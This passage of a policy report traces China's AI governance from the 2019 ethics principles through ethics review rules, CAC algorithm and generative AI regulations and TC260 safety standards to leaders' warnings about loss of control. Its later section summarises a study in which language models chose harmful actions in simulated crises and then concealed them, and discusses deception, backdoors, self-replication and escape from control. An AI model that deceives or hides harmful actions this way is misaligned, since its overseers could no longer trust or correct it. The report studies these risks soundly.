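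The supposedly more open process almost removed the subject of advanced AI, while both Chinese texts kept a sentence on it. The Chinese texts probably kept it because Zeng and Huang were already interested in the question, and two such members on a committee of seven can get a sentence included. No one on the Chinese side is publicly known to have threatened to resign over the subject.

The Partnership on AI faced a similar complaint from Access Now, an international digital rights group, which resigned in October 2020. It wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that allows mass surveillance, and the Partnership was not going to call for one. This criticism is serious because non-profits had plenty of seats, but even a majority has little influence if the companies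 can ignore what the members agree on.

Even so, the criticism had results in Europe. The EU group's policy recommendations of June 2019 called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, although Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl shared responsibility for drafting them. The AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The Act does not cover military uses, so it did not restore Metzinger's red line on weapons. The public dispute may not have caused these bans, but it gave legislators and journalists a list of what the group had dropped. In an April 2019 op-ed, extracted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* page, Metzinger wrote that he was "not proud" of the compromise but called it the best text in the world on the subject. Neither Chinese text existed at the time.

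### How real was consultation in China?

Deliberation played a part in China's principles as well as Europe's; Chinese officials did not simply dictate them. The seven members of Xue's committee were scholars and company researchers, not ministry staff, and they asked for outside views. Companies held two of the seven seats, a smaller share than in the EU group. Arcesati calls the Chinese debate a "multi-stakeholder conversation" that takes place within limits set by the party-state. Chinese scholars also disagree about public involvement. Arcesati mentions Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has argued for public participation and oversight in questions of technology ethics.

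The public also had some influence, mostly from outside these processes. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring customers to enter by face recognition, and won. The case set off a wide debate about facial data, and other lawsuits followed. Lawmakers later tightened the rules on biometric data. Chinese citizens could therefore push back against a company, at least when the Party did not see the question as one of state security.

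Outsiders can trace the removal of the EU's red lines because members described it to journalists and the draft and comments are public. They have no way to find out whether Megvii or JD.com asked for changes to the Chinese principles. Evidence of industry capture is therefore much easier to find in Brussels than in Beijing, so a longer list of European scandals does not show that companies had more influence there.

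A second weakness is that nobody in the Chinese process was responsible for representing people whom AI might harm. Academics can raise such concerns, as CESI's specialists did in 2018 when they warned about officials misusing data. But they had no duty to do so, and a ministry that found the warning inconvenient could leave them off the next committee.

### From principles to review committees

The eight principles were not binding. Over the next four years they contributed to a system of binding rules, although that system came mainly from science policy and medicine rather than from AI. One reason for the rules was the researcher He Jiankui's announcement in November 2018 that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies, which embarrassed the Chinese government and exposed its weak supervision of research.

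On 25 September 2021 the committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norm on controllability is much clearer than in 2019. People must have the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time and to shut the system down, and AI must be "always under human control". This partly answers who should be in control, and it came two years before warnings about loss of control became common in China. But CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation, notes that the committee did not specify any enforcement measures or punishments.

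In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, which gave the subject the backing of the top leadership. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) is an English translation. The offices set out five principles: human well-being, the right to life, fairness, control of risks, and openness. They also ordered institutions working in the life sciences, medicine and AI to set up ethics review committees if their research involved sensitive areas.

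The drafters put the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and the participation of many parties (多方参与) in the same sentence. CSET's translators rendered the second phrase as "multilateral participation", but the Chinese does not refer to relations between states. Elsewhere the two offices encouraged "reasonable participation" by stakeholders and the public, but their instructions about the public mostly concern education, including guiding people to view controversial research "scientifically".

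MOST then turned the opinions into procedure. It published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for a month, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). Ten bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the final trial measures that autumn, which took effect on 1 December 2023. MIIT and nine other departments adopted a separate version for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and published it two weeks later. MIIT had consulted companies, universities and research institutes on the draft, as Geopolitechs reported, and invited public comments.

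### How an ethics review works

The procedure below combines China's general ethics review rules of 2023, which CSET translates in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), with its 2026 rules for AI, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Suppose a company wants to develop a companion chatbot for lonely people.

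1. *Setting up a committee.* The company appoints at least seven people, including specialists in AI, ethics and law and at least one person from another organisation. It registers the committee on a national platform within 30 days. A company that cannot manage this may pay an outside service centre to do the review.
2. *Applying.* The project leader assesses the ethical risks. If the project could affect people's dignity, health or public order, among other things, the leader applies for a review. The application covers the algorithm, the sources of the data, the testing methods, the intended users and a plan for emergencies.
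3. *Choosing a procedure.* The committee decides whether the file is complete. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, a review should take no more than 72 hours.
4. *Meeting.* For an ordinary review at least five members attend, with the different specialisms among them. They can invite outside experts, who have no vote. They ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the design is fair, whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether its workings are clear enough, whether logs make it traceable, and whether it protects privacy.
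5. *Deciding.* Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. Under the general rules this takes two-thirds of the members present. The applicant has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.
6. *Expert re-examination.* The companion chatbot probably needs a further check, because it could strongly affect users' emotions. A provincial government or a ministry forms a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the company's committee. The panel has 30 days to decide whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable.
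7. *Following up.* The committee looks at the project again at least every 12 months, or every six months if it needed the expert panel. It can suspend or stop the work. The company also reports to the national platform every year.

Only three kinds of AI work need review by the expert panel: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with risks to safety or health. All three were already on the 2023 list, along with four kinds of biomedical research, such as editing the genes of human embryos.

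On paper, this is more than many Western countries require. American law requires review boards to examine much of the research on human subjects, but a company can build an AI model without consulting one. The Chinese procedure also put some of the 2019 principles into practice. "Controllable" had been a vague quality of AI systems, but by 2026 a committee had to assess whether a particular project was controllable before work started.

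The procedure has several weaknesses. The company picks and funds its own committee, although the rules require it to let the members work independently. Hospitals elsewhere review their own research similarly, but a hospital usually has less money at stake in a single project than an AI company does. The rules set no fines, so officials must rely on other laws to punish violations. Committees do not have to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how many projects they have rejected.

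The biggest gap for frontier AI is that training a very capable general-purpose model does not by itself require review by the expert panel, and neither does a model's ability to help make weapons or copy itself. A chatbot used by millions of people could still require review because it can influence public opinion. But the 2026 rules may waive the panel for services that already go through the CAC's filing, if that filing covers ethical requirements. The most widely used models are therefore the most likely to skip the independent experts and be reviewed instead by the CAC, whose checks have concentrated on political content.

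It is too early to tell how well the reviews work. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot in provinces with national AI industry zones, and its tasks included guiding organisations in setting up ethics committees and building service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The general rules had required such committees since December 2023. Officials were still helping organisations create them two and a half years later, so many AI developers probably did not have a working one.

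## 2021 to 2025: Binding rules for algorithms and generative AI

The 2019 ethics principles were not binding, but between March 2022 and August 2023 the CAC and other agencies brought in three binding rules for companies. These went further than the principles on some points. The Governance Expert Committee had called only for explainability to "continuously improve", whereas the rule on recommendation algorithms gave users a right to an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights.

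The first two rules came from the Party's wish to control information, not from the principles. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how other people's concerns later entered the rules.

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis (synthetic media) | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Who must comply | Platforms whose algorithms rank content, set prices or schedule workers | Providers of tools that generate or edit text, images, audio or video, and the firms that supply their technology | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
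| Duties on content | Promote "mainstream value orientations"; let staff intervene in lists of hot topics | Produce no fake news; review prompts and outputs; label synthetic content | Uphold "Core Socialist Values"; stop and remove illegal output, correct the model and report the case |
| Other duties | Let users switch off recommendations; no unreasonable price discrimination; protect workers' pay and rest | Remind users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice | Use lawful training data; keep users' inputs confidential |
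| Issued by | CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | CAC and six other bodies |

### News feeds and delivery riders

The rule on recommendation algorithms goes back to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China, and an algorithm picked each reader's stories. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

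The Party could tolerate private news websites because it could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao had handed that decision to software. This explains why the rule requires platforms to let staff overrule the algorithm on "top searches" and "hot topics". The requirement literally gives humans control of an AI system, but its purpose is to keep the front page in line with official priorities.

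The users' rights developed more slowly, moving from an industry pledge to certification to a legal duty in about three years. In 2019 the CAC asked the CAICT-led industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge committing companies to respect users' right to choose, among other things, and by 2020 the alliance was certifying "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. Meanwhile, a CAC regulation of December 2019 told platforms to respect that right without explaining what it meant. Under the 2022 rule, it means users can turn recommendations off and delete the tags that platforms use to personalise them.

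One article of the rule concerns workers rather than online content. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98% of the food delivery market, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and some died. The reporting relied on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists. The story caused a public outcry, and in July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft rule followed a month later, with an article on workers' pay and rest. Advisers who had helped to draft the rule told Sheehan that the magazine story was the reason for that article. Meituan now says its system makes four estimates of each delivery time and uses the longest, though anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling.

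The riders had no part in this. Police often detained strike leaders, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser. Journalists and academics could raise riders' grievances with the regulator, but riders could not organise and choose their own representatives.

### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 a clip from a 1990s television series went viral after an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's. Within months, the legislature added a ban on faking a person's likeness to its civil code amendments. After the outcry over the ZAO app that summer, the CAC and two other agencies rushed out a vague rule requiring labels on fake video and audio. A fuller rule was clearly coming, and Tencent, which owns games, a film studio and streaming platforms, had a lot to lose from it.

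In May 2020 Tencent Research Institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead and asked governments for a tolerant and prudent approach. State media had never used the term before. In January 2022 the CAC put the term in the title of its draft rule.

The CAC adopted Tencent's term, "deep synthesis", and Tencent's report may also have led it to write a broader rule. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent's researchers had described many kinds of AI-generated content, and the CAC's definition covered many of them, including text. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters, or whether their definition would have been as broad without the report.

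### The algorithm registry

The most useful tool these rules gave the CAC is a registry of algorithms. Chinese officials also keep registers of websites, construction projects, books and car colours, mostly as plain records. Under the rule on recommendation algorithms, a company whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must file the algorithm's name, type and use, along with a security self-assessment report, within ten working days of starting the service.

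The public sees only a short description of each algorithm. The CAC's user manual shows that officials also ask for the open-source and self-built datasets behind the algorithm, and ask whether its input data include biometric or identity information. A single app can need more than five filings, one for each algorithm. At first officials could not do much with the filings. In one meeting, ByteDance staff had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

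That changed in 2023, when chatbots arrived. Regulators began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied with the model, and companies had to go back and forth with them before launch. The register had become close to a licensing system, although the new rule on generative AI only referred companies to the existing filing procedure.

The idea of an algorithm registry has two possible origins. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. That directory covers algorithms used by city agencies so that citizens can check on their government, whereas the Chinese registry covers companies. Sheehan sees the same pattern throughout these rules, which give citizens meaningful protection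 from companies but not from the party-state.

### How the CAC makes a rule

In his 2023 paper Sheehan describes Chinese AI rule-making as a funnel with four layers:

1. Something changes in the world, such as a new app or a leap in what AI can do.
2. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine whether it counts as a problem, and of what kind.
3. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions.
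4. Ministries and Party bodies bargain over a text.

Ideas move back and forth between these layers. Xi does not seem to have managed the AI rules personally, since state media do not credit him with them and the rules lack the uncompromising style of policies he directed. Most of the work happened in the last two layers.

One bureau of the CAC leads the drafting and may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, some of whom write parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, then back to the ministries. Agencies that sign the final text can add their own concerns. The market regulator did not issue the draft rule on recommendation algorithms, but it signed the final version, which added a clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices.

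Sheehan's account of where the ideas came from is convincing because he can trace words and clauses through dated articles and drafts. His account of private deliberations is less certain because it relies partly on advisers, who may overrate their own influence. The open debate may also have been specific to that period. Sheehan thought it was lively partly because ministries had not yet developed interests to defend. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that academic discussion now seemed to have little effect on policy, and that the CAC was working through TC260's technical documents instead of rushing to issue new binding rules.

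### The generative AI rule, April to July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the agencies signed the deep synthesis rule. The text of that rule already covered chatbots, but labels are a poor remedy for what a chatbot might write, and the rule did not apply to services that ran offline. The CAC published a draft rule for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Sun and Zeng record in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that comments closed on 10 May and that companies and legal experts also made their views public. Seven bodies issued the final text on 10 July.

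The table compares DigiChina's version of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; an explicit exemption for research and use that do not serve the public |
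| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Companies take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve data on these points |
| Bad output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
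| Before launch | A security assessment and algorithm filing for every public service | Only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Companies sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Privacy | No profiling of users from what they type | No collection of unnecessary personal information; the ban on profiling is gone |
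| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own; warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

The scope probably changed less than it appears to in English. In the Chinese draft, the clause on research and development can be read as applying only to those who also serve the public, and the final text made that limit explicit.

The changes on accuracy and training data mattered far more. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and nobody knew how to prevent this completely, so a company that followed the draft literally could not have launched a chatbot. The three-month deadline was similarly impractical, because retraining does not guarantee that a model will never repeat a mistake. Companies had good arguments on these points. The case for dropping the ban on profiling is much weaker, because the ban was feasible and protected users.

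The drafters kept the political clause almost intact, including its prohibitions on subversion, separatism and harm to national unity, but dropped a catch-all ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order". They also allowed the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

The CAC issued the draft alone, but the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the education and police ministries, and the broadcasting regulator also signed the final text. The final text has new articles on encouraging innovation, sharing computing power and opening up public data, and it adds the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis. These changes seem to reflect the interests of the economic and science ministries. The final text also promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation, much as Tencent had asked for in 2020, but Chinese officials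 had used that phrase about new industries for years. Sheehan reports that there was intense debate and bureaucratic wrangling over the rule, and that the government was reconsidering the trade-off between political security and AI development. It is not publicly known which comments led to which changes.

### Taking a chatbot through the tests

The rule requires a security assessment but does not explain how to do one. The details are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, which lists 31 risks in five groups.

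| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
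| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or automatic control | 20 |

Suppose a start-up wants to launch a general chatbot in the spring of 2024, using a model it has trained itself.

1. *Choosing data.* It samples each source before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which covers the first four groups of risks, it must not use the source. It checks again after collection.
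2. *Checking the training data.* Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks, so 160 bad items are the most they can find. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, where the pass rate is 98%.
3. *Preparing the tests.* The start-up compiles at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and keeps both up to date.
4. *Testing the answers.* It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot. People, keyword filters and a classifier (a model trained to recognise bad content) each judge a sample, and at least 90% of the answers must pass every time.
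5. *Testing refusals.* It asks 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.
6. *Signing and filing.* The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality sign the report, which goes to the regulator with the filing.

After launch, the start-up must suspend users who enter illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day.

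In the refusal test, the questions that a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive, and has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

The company also writes its own test questions and may score the results itself. It can report that it does not meet a requirement, as long as it explains why. TC260 did not specify how many failures would cause a filing to be rejected, so the regulator decides.

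### What the national standard dropped

In April 2025 a revised version became national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect that November. DeepSeek had joined the drafting organisations, which were again companies, universities and state institutes, with no civil society group among them. The main changes were:

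- *Numbers.* The main text keeps the 5% limit on bad sources and the 90% pass rate for answers. The sample sizes, the other pass rates and the refusal rates moved to an appendix "for reference", as did the list of 31 risks.
- *Supply chains.* Companies no longer have to assess the supply chain of their chips and software, or build only on foundation models that someone has already filed.
- *New technical checks.* Companies must regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a user's own device need safety logs and updates.
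- *Sensitive uses.* "Social governance" and "public security" joined medicine and finance among the uses that need protection in proportion to the risk. This goes a little way towards covering the state's own uses of AI, which the 2017 plan had left without safeguards.

The standard also lacks the 2024 document's passage on long-term risks, which covered deception, self-replication, AI that modifies itself, malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, placed this passage in an initial draft of the technical document, but CSET's translations show a different order. The passage is not in the general provisions of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It appeared in the version published in February 2024, but not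 in the May draft of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024).

The passage therefore had official status but little effect. None of the 31 risks corresponded to it, and it had no test, sample size or pass rate. It may have been removed because a national standard should contain requirements that an assessor can check, and an instruction to "pay close attention" can't be checked. TC260 had not lost interest in these risks, which it discussed at length in the Framework four months later, but the text that companies use for their filings no longer included them.

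### Political content and physical danger

CSET's introduction to the May 2024 draft describes it as focused mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The draft's question requirements fit that description better than its list of risks does. Companies must write at least 50 questions on each political risk but only 20 on each risk to privacy or health. Only eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", and some of those, such as terrorism and violence, would worry any government. Several of the other risks, such as privacy and discrimination, are familiar from Western rules. The list does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could count instructions for making a nerve agent as "other content prohibited by laws", but companies do not have to test for them.

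In these documents, anquan therefore mostly means the CAC's content security, with consumer protection added. Physical danger is a minor concern, covered in the provisions on medicine, automatic control and critical infrastructure.

The best reply is that the filing system matters more than its first use, because regulators can apply it to new risks without having to build one from scratch. Ng argued in 2024 that if regulators became worried about AI helping to develop biological weapons, they could ask developers to cover this in the self-assessments they already submit. Sheehan makes a similar point about the registry, which ministries can reuse in each new rule. The registry's history supports them, since regulators turned it from a record into something close to a licence within about a year.

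There are three difficulties with using it this way:

- *Pass rates.* A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm. For weapons, a model that gives useful help one time in ten has failed. Testers would need to search for the worst answer that a determined expert can get out of a model, which is a different skill from averaging over a question bank.
- *The trigger.* A company has to file because its service can influence the public, whatever the model is capable of. The generative AI rule exempts models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, and a system that escaped its developers' control might do so before any launch.
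- *The examiners.* The CAC's experience is in judging content. Checking claims about biology or self-replication would take specialists from elsewhere.

Regulators could solve all three problems by rewriting the tests, changing the trigger and bringing in other institutions. They had an obvious chance to start with the tests when drafters rewrote TC260-003 as a national standard. Over those 14 months, the drafters added checks for backdoors and rules for models on phones, but nothing on weapons, deception or self-replication.

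## 2023 to 2026: Scientists and Party leaders on loss of control

While TC260's drafters were removing deception and self-replication from the rules for chatbots, several of China's best-known scientists were warning that advanced AI could escape human control. Party leaders said nothing so specific in 2023. By July 2026 Xi Jinping was calling for measures against "loss of control", and that November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是), published an essay that treated AI as a possible threat to human survival.

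### What the scientists argued

Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, has gone furthest. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for laboratories to pause training the most powerful models. He also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term.

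Zeng's argument about the long term, as MIRI quotes it from several occasions, is that a superintelligence might be so much more capable than people that it would see them as people see ants. He adds that many expect it to compete with people for resources, that nobody has given it "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some could take decades. The comparison with ants is the weak part of the argument, because ants did not design people, whereas developers design AI and might be able to build in some concern for humans. But Zeng's main claim is that nobody yet knows how to do this. He repeated it in 2026 at the discussion that Senator Sanders convened, saying there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

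Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and Turing Award winner, worries more about deception. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in June 2025, and he called for attention to "existential risks". A few months earlier, researchers from two institutions he leads had helped to test this in *Nuclear Deployed*, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The team ran 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in high-stakes situations such as wars. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up, and the models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. The researchers built the dilemmas themselves, so the results show what models can do under pressure but give little indication of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

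Zhang Ya-Qin, who was president of Baidu when it joined the Partnership on AI and later moved to Tsinghua, also signed the extinction statement. In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Zhang, Yao and Xue Lan wrote with the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Chinese leaders have since adopted some of the warning, but none of their texts described below includes a spending target.

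Xue's own remarks are milder. MIRI, which campaigns on extinction risk, counts Xue among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the only remark it quotes from Xue is a complaint about policy, that international agreements on AI are "fragmented". The *Science* article is better evidence that Xue takes the extreme risks seriously.

### Why leaders might listen

Scholars helped shape the CAC's rules, so the opinions of leading scientists are, as Logogram argues, some guide to what officials may do next. The Politburo regularly hears such advice at study sessions, held roughly every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech. Gao Wen, a member of the Strategic Advisory Committee, lectured at the first session on AI, in 2018. In July 2024 Gao joined Zhang, Zeng and Bengio at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai.

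Yao, Zeng and Xue also hold leading positions in CnAISDA. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, organised by the main regulator, the CAC, published a report that Zeng had co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report, to which about 40 experts contributed, described risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures, including the suspension of dangerous experiments. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

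But the scientists' access to Party leaders did not necessarily give them influence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. The lecturer at the Politburo's second session on AI, in April 2025, was Zheng Nanning, an academician who had started a driverless-car competition and worked mainly on computer vision. If the leadership had wanted a briefing on superintelligence, Yao or Zeng would have been a more obvious choice.

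### The leaders' words

The leaders' texts differ a great deal in authority.

| Date | Text | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Official summary | Sets the general line for ministries |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party resolution | Officials must carry out its tasks by 2029 |
| 2024 | Study guide to the decision | Official commentary for Party members | Explains the tasks without adding any |
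| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Spoken remarks to foreigners | Binds nobody |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Official summary of a speech by Xi | Officials take it as direction |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Full text of a public speech | Officials take it as direction, though many of the listeners were foreign |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Signed article in the Party's theory journal | Orders nothing, but shows what the Party is willing to print |

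In a statement in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) and the prevention of risks, and for a better environment for innovation. The Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so it is unclear whether its members meant anything beyond better chatbots. The Politburo did not say which risks it meant.

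At the Security Council meeting that Zeng addressed in July 2023, Chinese Ambassador Zhang Jun said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humans must be able to press a stop button.

At home, the Third Plenum next called for a system to supervise AI safety. Its decision tied the subject to national security, which gives security officials a reason to care about it. *The Economist* reported in August 2024 that the study guide for Party members went further and told them to give up "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The guide also said that AI must always remain controllable. It is some of the better evidence that Party leaders' concern is sincere, since few foreigners read manuals for Party members.

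Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025. He compared safety to the brakes that let a car go faster, because without them a driver "cannot confidently step on the accelerator", according to the transcript from Geopolitechs. Ding also warned of a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a likely and obvious danger that people ignore. He was referring to uncontrolled competition between countries, though commentators sometimes take the rhino to be AI itself. Concordia AI pointed out that top officials rarely use the term, and that government action tended to follow when they used it about finance.

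Two domestic measures followed within weeks, and neither got much attention abroad. The government's revised emergency plan of 25 February 2025 added AI to the hazards that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a study session on public security, Xi grouped AI safety with disaster prevention and food and drug safety.

The April 2025 study session was more contentious. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The experts in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025) disagreed about how much was new:

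- Scott Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement yet of AI safety concerns, and expected regulation to follow soon.
- Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention large language models, general-purpose AI or superintelligence.
- Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle view. No Chinese leader had called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and a whole paragraph on safety was unusual, but Xi named no specific danger.

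Singer also argued that Xi had borrowed the idea of AI as a "global public good" from the Venice statement of September 2024, which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scientists in Venice applied the phrase to AI safety, while Xi applied it to AI itself, in a passage about sharing technology with poorer countries.

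Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the text best. The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" dates to at least the 2018 study session, and the 2025 summary contains nothing about a system that resists its operators.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

That changed in January 2026, when Xi used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) about future technologies in general at another Politburo study session, and state media then applied it to AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. The phrase is less vague than the old slogan word "controllable" (可控). In June Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that people could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to The Star's *Li* (2026).

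Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July was the first known time he spoke of loss of control specifically about AI. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". He also asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost the same list he had given in April 2025.

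Rebecca Arcesati examined another phrase, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026). An inherent risk comes from the technology itself, so the phrase may reflect concern about flaws in how models are built. Arcesati still doubted that Chinese leaders were worried about alignment in the Western sense. A day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. On that definition, a person who lets a machine make all their decisions has lost control, even if the machine does what its makers intended.

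### The *Qiushi* essay

The essay of 16 November 2026 comes much closer to the Western sense. Its author, who signed as Qing Yuan (青原), wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraints". Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might appear. Such unexpected goals are roughly what researchers mean by misalignment. Xi's July speech contains no such warning, although much of the essay expands on that speech.

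*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst" rather than an "intelligence explosion". English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for AI that improves itself faster and faster, so the looser reading would weaken the link to that theory. Under either translation, the same sentence refers to a danger to survival. Elsewhere the author wrote that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older assessment methods cannot predict their limits, which supports the stronger reading.

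The idea is also less typical of Chinese thinking than the rest of the essay. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that Chinese researchers tend to expect general intelligence to emerge gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world. They talk less about a sudden intelligence explosion in software.

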